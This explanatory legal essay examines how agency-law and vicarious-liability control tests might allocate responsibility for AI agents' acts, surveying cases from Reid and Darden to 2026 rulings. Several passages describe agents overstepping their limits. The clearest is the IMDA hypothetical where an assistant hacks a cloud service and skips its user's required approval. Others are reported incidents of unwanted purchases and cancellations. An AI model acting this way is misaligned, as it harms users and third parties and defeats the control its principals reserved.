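# Multi-factor tests for deciding who controlled an AI agent's action

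## Control tests and the people behind an AI agent

A control test is any legal test that makes responsibility depend on who controlled a person, a thing or an act. Courts use such tests to decide whether an employer pays for a worker's mistake, whether a representative's deal binds the company behind it, or whether a drunk person asleep in a parked car has committed the same offence as a drunk driver. They often weigh a list of circumstances to decide who had control. Control is also one of the first things lawyers and regulators now look for when they ask who should answer for the acts of an AI agent. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service.

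In Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's note on travel contracts, a traveller asks an AI travel assistant to book a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples for the weekend. The assistant books one in Naples, Florida, but the traveller's flight goes to Rome, and the hotel gives no refunds. It is hard to say whose act this booking was, because the traveller wanted a different hotel and nobody at the hotel, the booking site or the AI company picked this one. Real users have had similar trouble. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes an assistant that cancelled a user's flight and ran up a $200 restaurant no-show fee.

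In open-ended delegation, a person sets the result and leaves the AI agent to work out how to achieve it. The anonymous position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* says that users of AI agents delegate outcomes rather than clicks. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, describes what happens when someone tells an AI agent to plan and book a holiday. The software breaks the goal into steps (choose a place, search for rooms, keep to the budget) and then carries them out, down to downloading the boarding passes. With an older booking website, the question of who controlled the booking hardly comes up, because the customer picks the hotel from a list and presses the button.

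Some requests are more open-ended than others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes several ways requests vary, including how coarse the goal is, how much freedom the request leaves over the sub-tasks, how closely anyone monitors the work and whether anyone can undo the effects. A request to make a nonrefundable booking without supervision is much more open-ended than a request for a draft email that the user will read before sending.

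*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that this should trouble the law because tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has so far relied on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee uses and harms. When AI causes harm, the law can usually find someone responsible if one of the two holds. Open-ended delegation weakens both, since the user no longer picks the steps and the developer cannot predict them. That is a fair description of the Naples booking, but the claim about the developer's foresight is open to dispute. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports discussions among lawyers, academics and company representatives convened by Singapore's infocomm and media regulator. Some members said that everyone in the trade knows AI agents do unexpected things, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable, and that how much autonomy to allow is a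 design choice somebody made.

### Who can set what

The person or company behind an AI agent's action may be hard to identify. Morgan Lewis observes that a single chat window may connect the user to software developed by one company and operated by another, along with several booking platforms and a separate payment provider. For most purposes, four roles matter. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds it into a product or service and sets its permissions. The user gives the agent its task. Tool providers supply what the agent acts through, such as the connection to a hotel's booking system. The table draws mainly on the IMDA group's lists of what each party does and does not control.

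| Party | What it can set | How it can stop the AI agent | What it cannot set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and method; built-in safety limits; permitted uses | Cut off access, if the model runs on its own servers | What deployers and users do with the model |
| Tool provider | What the tool does; access controls; limits on the rate of use | Refuse or restrict access to the tool | When the AI agent calls the tool, and for what |
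| Deployer | System instructions; choice of tools; permissions to read, write or delete; points at which a human must approve | Pause or roll back the work; withdraw permissions | The model's underlying behaviour; failures of outside tools |
| User | The task; limits written into the request; approvals | Refuse an approval; stop using the product | The design of the system; failures of outside tools |

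The roles can overlap or be divided. A developer that sells its own assistant to the public is also a deployer, and IMDA splits the deployer's role between the company that builds the AI agent and the company that runs it in its business. The group considered treating a private user as a deployer because she had written standing limits for her assistant, but decided against it. The other party to the transaction usually has little say, but it can sometimes block AI agents. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the airline announced its ban on 11 November 2026.

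Two features of this arrangement matter for any test of control. First, the developer has the most influence over how the model behaves in general but knows the least about the particular job, while the user knows the job but can change very little about the model. Second, the instructions are ranked. The model receives a user's request together with the deployer's system instructions, which the user often cannot see, and *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that developers' instructions override users' for reasons of safety and security.

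Nobody can sue or prosecute the AI system itself because it has no legal personality, as the Law Commission points out. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and obligations that includes owning property, entering contracts and appearing in court in one's own name, according to the commission's account in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025). Companies have it, and a legislature could in principle extend it to software. That alone would do little for the traveller, because an AI agent has no assets from which to pay for the hotel. *Agents Aren’t Agents* adds that the threat of liability does not restrain a model as it restrains human representatives.

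*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* summarises, was a dispute over refund advice from the airline's chatbot. According to Vonk's *When your agent promises something that is not true* (2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a legal entity in its own right and was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable", and the customer won. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms, published in July 2026, likewise starts from the premise that AI systems cannot themselves be liable, so the law has to allocate responsibility among others.

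This does not mean that one of those others must always be liable. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gap" for harm by an AI system for which no person is liable, but also points out that plenty of harm done by humans leads to no liability. Whether a gap is a defect depends on the purpose of the liability.

### Factors and bright lines

Suppose a neighbour is walking a dog when it bites a jogger. The neighbour held the lead, which suggests that the neighbour controlled the dog. But the owner had trained the dog, had asked the neighbour to let it run loose in the park, and was standing twenty metres away. Each of these facts is a factor, meaning that it counts for or against a finding of control but does not settle the question. In a totality-of-the-circumstances test, the decision-maker weighs all the relevant facts together, and no single fact is decisive. A bright-line rule depends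 on one or a few fixed facts and requires no weighing. For example, a rule might make the person named on the dog's licence pay, wherever that person was at the time.

The licence rule is quick to apply, but it gives the same answer even when the owner was abroad and the neighbour unleashed the dog against express instructions, which many people would find unjust. The totality test can treat that case differently, but neither owner nor neighbour can be sure of the result until someone has weighed the factors.

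Both methods are already in use for purchases by software. Companies often state in their terms that an AI assistant is a mere tool with no authority to bind anyone. Morgan Lewis treats that label as relevant but not necessarily conclusive, since other factors may also matter, such as the design of the service, the authority the company gave the assistant, what the company told the consumer and how confirmation worked. Banks use a simpler test. If a customer has authorised an AI agent to buy things, the bank regards a mistaken purchase as the customer's responsibility, according to an identity-security executive quoted in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*

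A bright-line rule can also favour the customer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 49 American states, lets customers reverse a mistaken automated transaction if the system gave them no means to prevent or correct the error, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) stresses that no contract term can take this right away. Basing the decision on one fact reduces argument in individual cases, but much depends on who chose that fact. Our traveller could lose under the bank's approach but win under the statute if the assistant never showed a confirmation screen.

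### Three questions under one name

In law, "Who was in control?" can mean at least three things, and a fact that is strong evidence on one may be weak evidence on another.

The question of who controlled an AI agent's action may be about a relationship. Agency law, which deals with people who act for others, asks whether two parties are principal and human agent. They are if the principal has shown that the other is to act on the principal's behalf, the other has consented, and the principal keeps a right of control. Courts ask a similar question to tell an employee from an independent contractor, because an employer is generally liable for an employee's wrongs even when the employer did nothing wrong (vicarious liability), while someone who hires a contractor generally is not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Both questions depend on the arrangement as a whole, including powers that nobody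 has used.

Control tests fit software badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals mainly with Indian law, accepts that a model cannot consent to act for anyone, but expects courts to look at the working facts and treat the AI agent as the deployer's instrument. A deployer that can configure, constrain and terminate the agent probably has control in the required sense. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers the user's position. A user who says "arrange a speaking slot" sets the goal but chooses none of the means, and so looks more like a contractor's client than an employer. Neither answer covers everyone. For example, the deployer's control over the software does little to settle what a traveller who used the agent owes the hotel.

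Attribution is a separate question from whether a relationship exists, because an act may fall outside the relationship. A delivery driver who takes the van to the seaside on a Sunday is still an employee, but the employer may not be responsible for the trip. In agency law, the test is whether the act was within the authority that the principal gave or appeared to give. In the law of vicarious liability, it is whether the act fell within the scope of employment, the range of acts for which the employer is responsible. For the Naples booking, the question would be whether the assistant had authority to complete a reservation or only to recommend one. The law firm Cripps explains that under UK consumer law, a business that deploys an AI agent is responsible for what it does as it would be for a human employee, even if another company supplied, trained or hosted the system.

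Attribution also tends to be hard to prove. Fortune (2026) describes a user who told an AI agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and who received one anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the AI company's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set.

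Finally, control can mean the power to do or stop an act at a given moment. Many drink-driving laws use this sense when they punish "actual physical control" of a vehicle, which needs no relationship with anybody else. Negligence, the law of careless harm, uses it more loosely. The IMDA group took what each party controlled as the starting point for what reasonable care required of it, and some members thought that control was also relevant to whether a party owed the victim any care at all. Different parties can hold the power to stop a system and the power to shape its design. In the Law Commission's example of an AI system for medical diagnosis, the healthcare provider can stop using the system at any time but may have had little control over its design, while the firm that prepared the training data never meets a patient but may have shaped the system a great deal.

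The IMDA paper illustrates how these factors can diverge with a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant, an AI agent from Company Y, whose terms say that users remain responsible for what it does. She tells it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down, so the agent breaks into the service's servers to get them and exposes other customers' files. In its logged reasoning, the agent considers consulting Alice but skips that step because she would be asleep and the class might fill up.

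Much about the relationship points to Alice. She chose the assistant, it was running her errand, and she had accepted Y's terms. The case against her on attribution is weak because the break-in went against her express instruction. The IMDA group thought that courts can "look through" an AI agent to the person behind it when the agent does as instructed, but found the matter much harder when it does not. As for power, Alice had reserved a veto, but only through a sentence in her request. Company Y could have built an approval step into the product, and the developer could have trained the model to follow such instructions more reliably. Lawyers distinguish the right to control, which is the power to direct how work is done even if nobody uses it, from exercised control, which is direction that somebody actually gave. Alice had some of each, though she was asleep at the time of the break-in.

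## The right to control in agency law

Alice could not use her veto while she was asleep, but in employment law a power may count even when nobody uses it. English and American courts took roughly a century and a half to reach that position. Vacca's *Uncertainty in Employee Status Across Federal Law* (2019) explains that masters were at first liable only for what they had ordered their servants to do. From about 1700, English courts began to hold masters liable for their servants' wrongs even if the masters had not authorised them, and by 1765 the jurist William Blackstone treated this as settled.

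Holding someone liable for the result of their own order is easy to justify, but Laski's *The Basis of Vicarious Liability* points to harder cases, in which the master authorised nothing or had even forbidden the act. Lawyers liked to justify liability with the Latin maxim that whoever acts through another acts in person, but Laski called it a stumbling block. Control was a better reason, since a master who could direct the servant's work might have prevented the harm.

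In the early nineteenth century, industry grew and many more people hired workers for a particular skill. They did not expect to pay for these workers' mistakes, because they could neither supervise the work effectively nor insure against negligence in it. By the middle of the century, courts in both countries had exempted people who hired independent contractors from vicarious liability. A worker was an independent contractor if the hirer had no right to control how the work was done. According to Vacca, this rule protected people who bought a service they could not realistically supervise. It also kept employers liable where they were at fault, such as for controlling the harmful work, failing to object to it, supervising it badly or choosing the wrong person.

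### Section 220 and its factors

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements. Courts don't have to follow them but often adopt them. Section 220 of the first Restatement of Agency (1933) defined a servant as a person who performs services in another's affairs and whose physical conduct in performing them is subject to the other's control or right to control. It listed nine factors for deciding whether someone was a servant, and a comment said the relationship could not be defined exactly. The second Restatement (1958), which Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* reprints in part, kept all nine and added a tenth, whether the hirer is in business.

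The Restatement lists the factors without grouping them, but they measure roughly three things: how much the hirer directs the work, how much the worker depends on the hirer economically, and how the two describe their relationship.

| What it measures | Factor in section 220 | Suggests an employee when |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the work | Control over details under the agreement | The hirer may dictate how the worker does the job |
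| Direction of the work | Local custom in that line of work | Employers in the area usually supervise such work |
| Direction of the work | Skill | The job needs little of it |
| Economic dependence | Distinct occupation or business | The worker has no separate trade |
| Economic dependence | Tools and place of work | The hirer supplies them |
| Economic dependence | Length of the engagement | It is long |
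| Economic dependence | Method of payment | The hirer pays by time, not by the job |
| Economic dependence | The hirer's regular business | The work is part of it |
| Economic dependence | Whether the hirer is in business | The hirer is |
| The parties' own description | What the parties believe | Both think that they are employer and employee |

Some factors could belong to two groups. Skill is evidence of how much direction a worker receives, because hirers seldom tell experts how to do their jobs, but it may also make it easier for the worker to set up in business alone. The parties' own description of their relationship counts for less than one might expect. *Rethinking the Worker Classification Test* (Pivateau, 2013) notes that an employer and a worker cannot simply agree on the worker's status, partly because a contract may misdescribe the job.

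The list also leaves the role of the other nine factors unclear, which matters in close cases. They might be indirect evidence of whether the hirer has a right to control, or they might make someone an employee even where that right is weak. Harper, a law professor who helped to draft a later Restatement on employment, complains in *Focusing the Multifactor Test for Employee Status* (2015) that section 220 never specifies which. Harper thinks the list points to the second answer, because it includes the extent of control as just one factor among ten.

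The current definition is in section 7.07 of the third Restatement, whose official text does not list factors. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human agent counts as an employee, even if unpaid, if the principal controls or has the right to control the "manner and means" of the work. The words "manner and means" distinguish employees from other human agents, who are also subject to some control by a principal. Someone selling a house can tell a broker the lowest acceptable price without having the right to control how the broker runs a viewing. Section 7.07 also covers the scope of employment, and the Arizona Supreme Court, for example, adopted it for that purpose in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*.

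Under both definitions, either exercised control or the right to control is enough. Suppose a bakery employs a driver and for ten years the owner never mentions the route, the speed or the state of the van, though the owner could have done so at any time. If only exercised control counted, the driver would be a contractor, and the owner would escape claims that a more careful employer would have to pay. That would defeat the nineteenth-century reasoning, since failing to object and failing to supervise are both failures to use a power.

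### The sculptor's case

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a further reason for caution about exercised control in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a dispute over the copyright in a statue. In 1985, the Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a group working to end homelessness, ordered a sculpture for a Christmas pageant from the sculptor James Earl Reid. CCNV's members had already settled the design, a Nativity scene with a life-sized homeless family on a steam grate. CCNV could not afford the bronze Reid proposed, so they agreed on a synthetic material and a limit of $15,000, with Reid donating his labour. Nobody wrote the agreement down or mentioned copyright. CCNV later wanted to take the statue on tour, but Reid thought the material was too weak and refused to hand it over. Each side then registered the copyright for itself.

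Under the Copyright Act of 1976, an employer owns the copyright in what an employee creates within the scope of employment, unless they agree otherwise in writing. CCNV gave Reid plenty of direction. One of its trustees, Mitch Snyder, showed him how homeless people lay on the grates, and from then on Reid sketched only reclining figures. Reid suggested suitcases or shopping bags for the family's belongings, but CCNV insisted on a shopping cart. The trial court ruled for CCNV because CCNV had directed Reid enough to get "what they, not he, wanted".

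CCNV argued that a hirer becomes the employer by having the right to control the product, or by actually controlling it. The Supreme Court rejected both tests. Anyone who commissions a work has a right to specify what it should look like, often until it is finished, so the right-to-control test would turn many commissions into employment. The actual-control test would depend on how closely the hirer had monitored production, so the parties would not know who owned the copyright until late in the work, or even until the end, and could hardly agree a sensible price at the start. The Court based both objections on the wording and purpose of the Copyright Act, but the point about timing applies more widely, because a right under an agreement exists from the first day, while nobody can be sure how much control a hirer will exercise until the job is over.

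The Court instead applied the general law of agency. It considered the hirer's right to control the manner and means of production, together with twelve other factors. Most of the evidence on direction favoured Reid. Sculpture is a skilled occupation, and he worked in his own studio, too far from Washington for CCNV to supervise him daily. Apart from the deadline, he was free to decide when and how long to work. CCNV had no right to assign him further projects.

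The evidence on economic dependence also pointed strongly to Reid being an independent contractor. He supplied his own tools and had complete discretion over hiring and paying assistants. The engagement lasted less than two months, and CCNV paid a sum that depended on his finishing one specific job, which is a common way to pay contractors. CCNV was not a business and did not regularly make sculptures. It paid no payroll or social security taxes for Reid, gave him no benefits and made no contributions to unemployment insurance or workers' compensation funds. CCNV did have a say over the details of the statue, but the Court held that this was not decisive.

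So Reid was a contractor, although CCNV could still become a co-owner of the copyright if a lower court found that the two sides had meant to merge their contributions into one work. The case was weaker than the number of factors suggests, because many of them followed from Reid having his own studio. A sculptor with an independent studio will usually also have his own tools, hours and assistants, and won't be on a client's payroll. The payment factor was also weaker than it looks, since the $15,000 was meant to cover the project's costs and not Reid's labour. Because nearly all the factors pointed the same way, the Court didn't have to say how a judge should weigh conflicting ones, such as a ten-year engagement and a worker's ownership of the tools.

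Harper points out that the Court also did not explain its choice of factors. The Court's list leaves out three items from section 220 (the parties' beliefs, local custom and whether the worker has a distinct occupation) and adds several others, including control over working hours, employee benefits and tax treatment.

### What Darden added

The next major case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nationwide Mutual Ins. Co. v. Darden* (1992). Robert Darden ran an insurance agency from 1962 to 1980 and had promised to sell only Nationwide's policies. Nationwide paid him commission and enrolled him in a retirement plan, whose benefits he would lose if he sold for competitors within 25 miles of his old office in the year after he left. Nationwide ended the relationship, Darden began selling for competitors from the same office, and Nationwide refused to pay the benefits. He could sue under the federal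 pensions statute only if he was an "employee", which the statute defines as "any individual employed by an employer".

A lower court had devised a test to serve the statute's purpose of protecting pensions. Darden would count as an employee under it if he had reasonably expected the benefits, relied on them and lacked the bargaining power to refuse the forfeiture clause. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this test and held that when a federal statute uses the word "employee" without a helpful definition, courts should presume that Congress meant the agency-law test, with *Reid*'s factors. That test has no formula, so a court must weigh every aspect of the relationship without treating any one as decisive.

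The justices admitted that these criteria were far from determinate but thought the lower court's test was worse. Darden had relied on the pension because he had saved little else for retirement. A colleague with an identical contract but more savings might have failed that test, and Nationwide would have had no way to work out who its employees were. The agency-law factors, by contrast, mostly concern facts that the employer knows. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Darden was an employee.

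The opinion also cites a 1987 ruling by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, that lists twenty factors. These cover day-to-day supervision in more detail than the Restatement does, including whether the hirer trains the worker, sets the order of the tasks, requires regular reports and has the right to dismiss the worker. The IRS has since grouped the evidence into behavioural control, financial control and the relationship of the parties. These categories are similar to the three groups in the table above.

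Eleven years after *Darden*, control regained some of its special status. In *Clackamas v. Wells* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether four doctors who owned shares in a clinic and sat on its board were also its employees, and it called control the "principal guidepost". A judge can therefore start with control and still follow *Darden*'s rule that no factor is decisive.

### Two rival readings of the list

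Judges have wide discretion when a list of factors has no single underlying question. Harper observes that they can count the factors equally, or rank some above others, without revealing the real reason for their decision. Two readings of the list are attempts to supply the missing question.

The economic realities test comes from the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. Courts ask whether workers depend economically on the hirer or are in business for themselves. They consider the hirer's control, the worker's skill, investment in equipment and chance of profit or loss, the permanence of the relationship, and whether the work is integral to the hirer's business. The Act defines "employ" to include to "suffer or permit" someone to work. In *Darden* the Supreme Court accepted that these words cover some people whom agency law would treat as contractors.

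Harper doubts that the economic-reality test is any clearer, since most of its factors also appear in the agency-law lists. In a 1987 case about farm workers, Judge Frank Easterbrook remarked that the test's name implied that the ordinary definition of a contractor was inconsistent with economic reality, and wondered how the American Law Institute and the courts of fifty states could have missed that reality. His criticism of the name is fair, but it is less damaging to the idea of dependence, which gives a judge a reason to consider who owns the tools even when nobody gives orders.

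The rival view is that the factors test for entrepreneurial opportunity, meaning the worker's freedom to make business decisions for personal gain. The Restatement of Employment Law (Harper et al.) adopts this view in section 1.01. Under that section, a hirer can be an employer by controlling the manner and means of the work, or by preventing the worker in some other way from operating as an independent businessperson. Such a person decides, for example, whether to hire assistants, whether to buy equipment and where to use it, and whether to serve other customers. On this view, control matters because a worker whose hirer dictates the hours and methods cannot run a business during those hours.

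In *FedEx Home Delivery v. NLRB* (2009), a case about whether delivery drivers counted as employees under the law on trade unions, a federal appeals court kept all the traditional factors but made "significant entrepreneurial opportunity for gain or loss" the most important. Pivateau welcomes the change but warns that a company could give its drivers business opportunities that exist only on paper. Pivateau would therefore treat workers as contractors only if they actually behave as entrepreneurs. Having the right to run a business would not be enough, although a hirer can be an employer because of a right to give orders that it never uses.

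Both readings fit Reid, who had his own studio and assistants and did not depend on CCNV for a living. They can give different answers for a courier who owns a van, may hire a helper and is free to work for anyone, but in practice gets every parcel from one firm. The entrepreneurial reading favours calling this courier a contractor, at least if the freedom is genuine. Under the economic realities test, dependence on one firm could well outweigh that freedom. Darden is hard to classify on either view, because he ran his own agency for eighteen years but had given up the right to sell for anybody else.

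### The Labor Department's position in 2026

The US Labor Department, which enforces the wage law, has changed its reading of the economic realities test several times. A rule that took effect on 11 March 2024 replaced one from January 2021, according to the department's *Small Entity Compliance Guide*. The law firm Taft's *Agency Update* (2025) describes the 2024 rule as a non-exhaustive analysis of six factors. On 1 May 2025, under a new administration, the department announced that it would return to its earlier approach in enforcement while it decided what to do with the 2024 rule.

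On 19 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor announced a replacement that is close to the 2021 version and takes effect on 22 January 2027. Dependence remains the underlying question, but the rule names two "core" factors: the nature and degree of control over the work, and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss through initiative or investment (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). Skill, permanence and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production may also help. The rule combines elements of each reading, since its second core factor is close to entrepreneurial opportunity.

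It also gives less weight to unused powers. The department advises that what the worker and the hirer actually do is more relevant than what their contract allows or what is possible in theory. In a dispute over overtime, the bakery owner's silence might therefore matter, although the right to give orders would still be relevant. The difference may arise partly because wage law protects people who depend on a job as it works in practice, while vicarious liability concerns an injured stranger who had no part in the arrangement.

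*DOL flips independent contractor switch back with new final rule* (Golden, 2026) reports that Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the test would bring greater clarity. The department has added 14 worked examples, some about truck drivers and people who find work through digital platforms. But the rule covers only the wage law and two related statutes, not tax law or state law, so a worker may still be an employee under one law and a contractor under another.

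### The specialist whom the hirer cannot direct

Suppose a shipping company employs a captain. Its directors have the right to give orders about anything on board, but none of them can navigate. Under the comments to section 220, which Harper quotes, ship's captains can be employees, as can full-time cooks, the managers of large corporations, and skilled artisans whose employer has neither the knowledge nor the wish to interfere with their methods. The employer's right of control may be "attenuated" in such jobs, according to a comment to section 7.07.

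The hirer's ability to supervise cannot explain why the captain is an employee and Reid, the sculptor, was a contractor. CCNV presumably could not have taught Reid how to model a figure, but the directors cannot supervise the captain's work either. This is a problem for the historical explanation that courts exempted the clients of contractors because those clients could not realistically supervise skilled work.

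One possible answer is that much control needs no expertise. The directors can choose the port, keep the ship in harbour during a storm or dismiss the captain. CCNV had some comparable powers, since it set a deadline and refused to pay for bronze, but it could not give Reid another job when the statue was finished, whereas the company can send the captain on another voyage. On this account, the right to control is largely a right to reassign a person, and someone who knows nothing about seamanship can hold it.

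The other factors point more simply to the captain being an employee. The company owns the ship, pays a salary year after year and makes its living from carrying cargo, and the captain cannot offer the vessel to another customer. Under the entrepreneurial reading, that last fact alone makes the captain an employee. Harper likewise treats professionals as employees if they have no opportunity to run a business of their own, however skilled they are.

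That is a good reason to give the captain a pension or the protection of employment law, but a weaker reason to make the company pay when the captain misjudges a turn and hits another ship, because no director could have spotted the mistake in time to correct it. If the company is to pay for the collision, the justification probably has to be something other than control, such as the company's choice of captain or its profit from the voyage.

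## Liability for another's act

A shipping company normally has to pay when its captain hits another vessel, even if its directors cannot navigate. A court first asks whether the relationship between the company and the captain can make the company liable for the captain's wrongs, and then whether this particular wrong was closely enough connected with that relationship. The company is vicariously liable only if both answers are yes.

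In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court's most recent full statement of the law, Lord Burrows stresses how unusual vicarious liability is. The employer pays for somebody else's wrong, so having trained and supervised the worker carefully is no defence.

### Detours and frolics

An employer is liable for an employee's wrong if the employee committed it within the scope of employment. Under a formula from John Salmond's 1907 textbook on torts, that scope covers wrongs the employer authorised and unauthorised ways of doing an authorised job. If a van driver speeds between deliveries and crashes, the employer is liable because the driver was doing an authorised job in an unauthorised way.

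A driver who leaves the route is a harder case. Lawyers call a minor departure a detour and an abandonment of the job a frolic. A driver who goes two streets out of the way for a sandwich is normally on a detour, and the employer remains liable. The Sunday trip to the seaside was a frolic, for which the employer is not liable. No fixed distance separates the two. Under the second Restatement of Agency, American courts consider whether the act was the kind of work the employee was hired to do, whether it happened substantially within the authorised time and place, and whether the employee meant at least partly to serve the employer. If the employee used force on someone, the courts also consider whether the employer could have expected it.

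Salmond's formula works badly for deliberate wrongs. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the warden of a school boarding house sexually abused boys in his care. Nobody could sensibly call this an unauthorised way of looking after children. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, instead asked how closely the abuse was connected with his duties, and held his employers liable because they had entrusted the boys to him. In Burrows's current formulation, the wrong must be so closely connected with authorised acts that a court can fairly and properly regard it as done in the course of the employment.

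Two cases against the supermarket chain Morrisons had opposite outcomes. In *Mohamud* (2016), a customer at a Morrisons petrol station asked to print some documents from a USB stick. The employee in the kiosk refused with racist abuse, ordered him to leave, followed him to his car, told him never to return and seriously attacked him. The Supreme Court considered what job Morrisons had given the employee and held the company liable, because he had been dealing with a customer when the trouble started.

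In *Morrison* (2020), an internal auditor at Morrisons called Skelton was assigned to pass payroll data to the company's external auditors. He did, but he also kept a copy, put it on a public website and sent it to newspapers on the day Morrisons was due to announce its results. He wanted revenge for disciplinary proceedings some months earlier. The employees whose details he had published sued Morrisons and lost, because Skelton was pursuing a vendetta against his employer and not furthering its business.

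The two outcomes are a little hard to reconcile, since hitting a customer did not further the business either, and Morrisons had given Skelton the data he misused. The cases probably differ because the kiosk employee hit the customer while dealing with him as part of his job, whereas Skelton had started a separate project aimed at his employer.

A long journey is not necessarily a frolic. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, decided *Bethel* in June 2026. Police in the Bahamas had arrested a woman for immigration purposes, and a senior immigration officer took custody of her. He drove her to a mechanic, her home, a fast-food restaurant, his office and several places that sold alcohol, then took her to his own house and raped her. The trial judge, quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *Vicarious Liability Continues to Attract Judicial Commentary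 at the Highest Level* (2026), decided that the officer had been "on a frolic of his own".

The Bahamian Court of Appeal and the Privy Council both held the state liable, although the route alone suggests otherwise. The officer had the power to detain people and was purporting to use it throughout, the woman believed that she was still under arrest, and the events followed one another without a break. The two were also not friends. Their only relationship came from the detention, and 12KBW's *BXB applied by Privy Council* quotes the Privy Council as saying that the rape "was an abuse of that relationship".

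The lack of a friendship mattered because of *BXB*. In 1990 Mark Sewell, an elder in a congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses, raped a member of the congregation in a back room of his house. She and her husband had been close friends of the Sewells for years, and she had gone in to talk to him about his depression. She might well have ended the friendship earlier if he had not been an elder. Another elder had also asked the couple to support him. The Supreme Court accepted that Sewell's position had helped to cause the situation, but held that causation was not enough for liability. He was not doing an elder's work at the time, and she was in the room as his friend.

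Her barrister argued that Sewell never took off his "metaphorical uniform" when he was with members of the congregation. Burrows replied that the organisation would then also be liable if Sewell crashed while driving his friends to the airport for a holiday.

### One worker and two possible controllers

Sometimes either of two businesses could be considered the employer when a worker causes an accident. For example, a company might hire out a crane with a driver on its payroll, who then injures someone while lifting the customer's cargo. Under the borrowed-servant doctrine, vicarious liability can pass from the crane company, as the permanent employer, to the customer who borrowed the driver.

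Those were roughly the facts of *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), where a harbour board hired out a crane and driver to a firm that loaded ships. The House of Lords put a heavy burden on the permanent employer, which could escape liability only by showing that the borrower had the right to control how the driver did the negligent act. A customer can usually tell a crane driver which crate to lift, but not how to work the levers. In *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012), known as *Christian Brothers*, Lord Phillips thought that this test made it almost impossible to transfer liability to the borrower, and that the judges may have intended that.

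For about 180 years, English courts assumed that when one business lent a worker to another, only one of them could be liable for what the worker did. That changed with *Viasystems* (2005). A factory owner had hired one firm to install air conditioning, that firm had subcontracted the ducting to a second, and the second had obtained fitters and their mates from a third, which supplied only labour. One of the mates crawled through some ducting and broke part of the fire protection system, which flooded the factory. The third firm employed him, but he was working under a supervisor whom the second had engaged. The Court of Appeal held the second and third firms both vicariously liable.

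The two judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice May asked who had been entitled to tell the mate how to do the work, and found that both firms had. Lord Justice Rix asked whether the mate was so much a part of both businesses that it was just to make both pay. Phillips preferred Rix's approach for cases of double liability. Under May's approach, unlike Rix's, a firm that could not give technical orders would escape liability even if the worker was fully part of its business.

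Control still matters a great deal when the candidates for liability are a contractor and its customer. In *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), a security firm supplied a nightclub with a doorman, who assaulted someone. The club's manager directed the door staff so actively that the Court of Appeal treated the club as the doorman's employer for the time being. The victim in *Burger v Risk Solutions* (2026) relied on that case. Two door supervisors who worked for a security firm, Risk Solutions, had restrained him outside a Wetherspoon pub in Guildford so forcefully that they dislocated his hip. The trial judge held the pub company liable because the head doorman in effect reported to the pub's duty manager. The High Court disagreed, and so did the Court of Appeal in June 2026.

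Cho, in *Were Wetherspoons vicariously liable for an assault committed by security staff* (2026), explains why. The contract left Risk Solutions responsible for directing and managing the guards and required it to cover any liability Wetherspoon incurred through their conduct. The guards also wore Risk Solutions' logo. Lord Justice Newey said that a court may need to look only at the contract's terms if nothing suggests that they differ substantially from reality. Burger has asked the Supreme Court to hear a further appeal on how double liability works when the wrongdoer is an independent contractor's employee (UK Supreme Court, *Burger v Risk Solutions BG Limited and another*, 2026).

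### Control in the English cases since 2012

*Christian Brothers* also involved two possible employers. The Institute of the Brothers of the Christian Schools is a Catholic teaching order whose members take vows of poverty and obedience. Some of them taught at St William's, a residential school for boys, and 170 men brought claims for abuse there between 1958 and 1992. The diocesan bodies that ran the school employed the brothers and no longer disputed their own liability. The Institute did not own the school or pay the brothers, who gave it their wages.

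The Supreme Court held the Institute liable as well, because its relationship with the brothers was "akin to" employment. It told them where to teach, its rules governed their conduct as teachers, and their teaching was its purpose. Lord Phillips listed five features of employment that usually make vicarious liability fair. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), the court extended the same reasoning to a prisoner who had negligently injured the catering manager while working in a prison kitchen. Lord Reed explained in that case that the five features do not carry equal weight.

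| Feature of employment in *Christian Brothers* | Its weight according to Reed in *Cox* |
|---|---|
| The employer is more likely to be able to pay and to have insurance | Seldom matters by itself |
| The worker was acting on the employer's behalf | Central, together with the next two |
| The work is likely to be part of the employer's business | Central |
| The employer created the risk by giving the worker this job | Central, and closely linked to the previous feature |
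| The employer had some control over the worker | Seldom matters by itself, but a complete lack of control would tend to defeat the claim |

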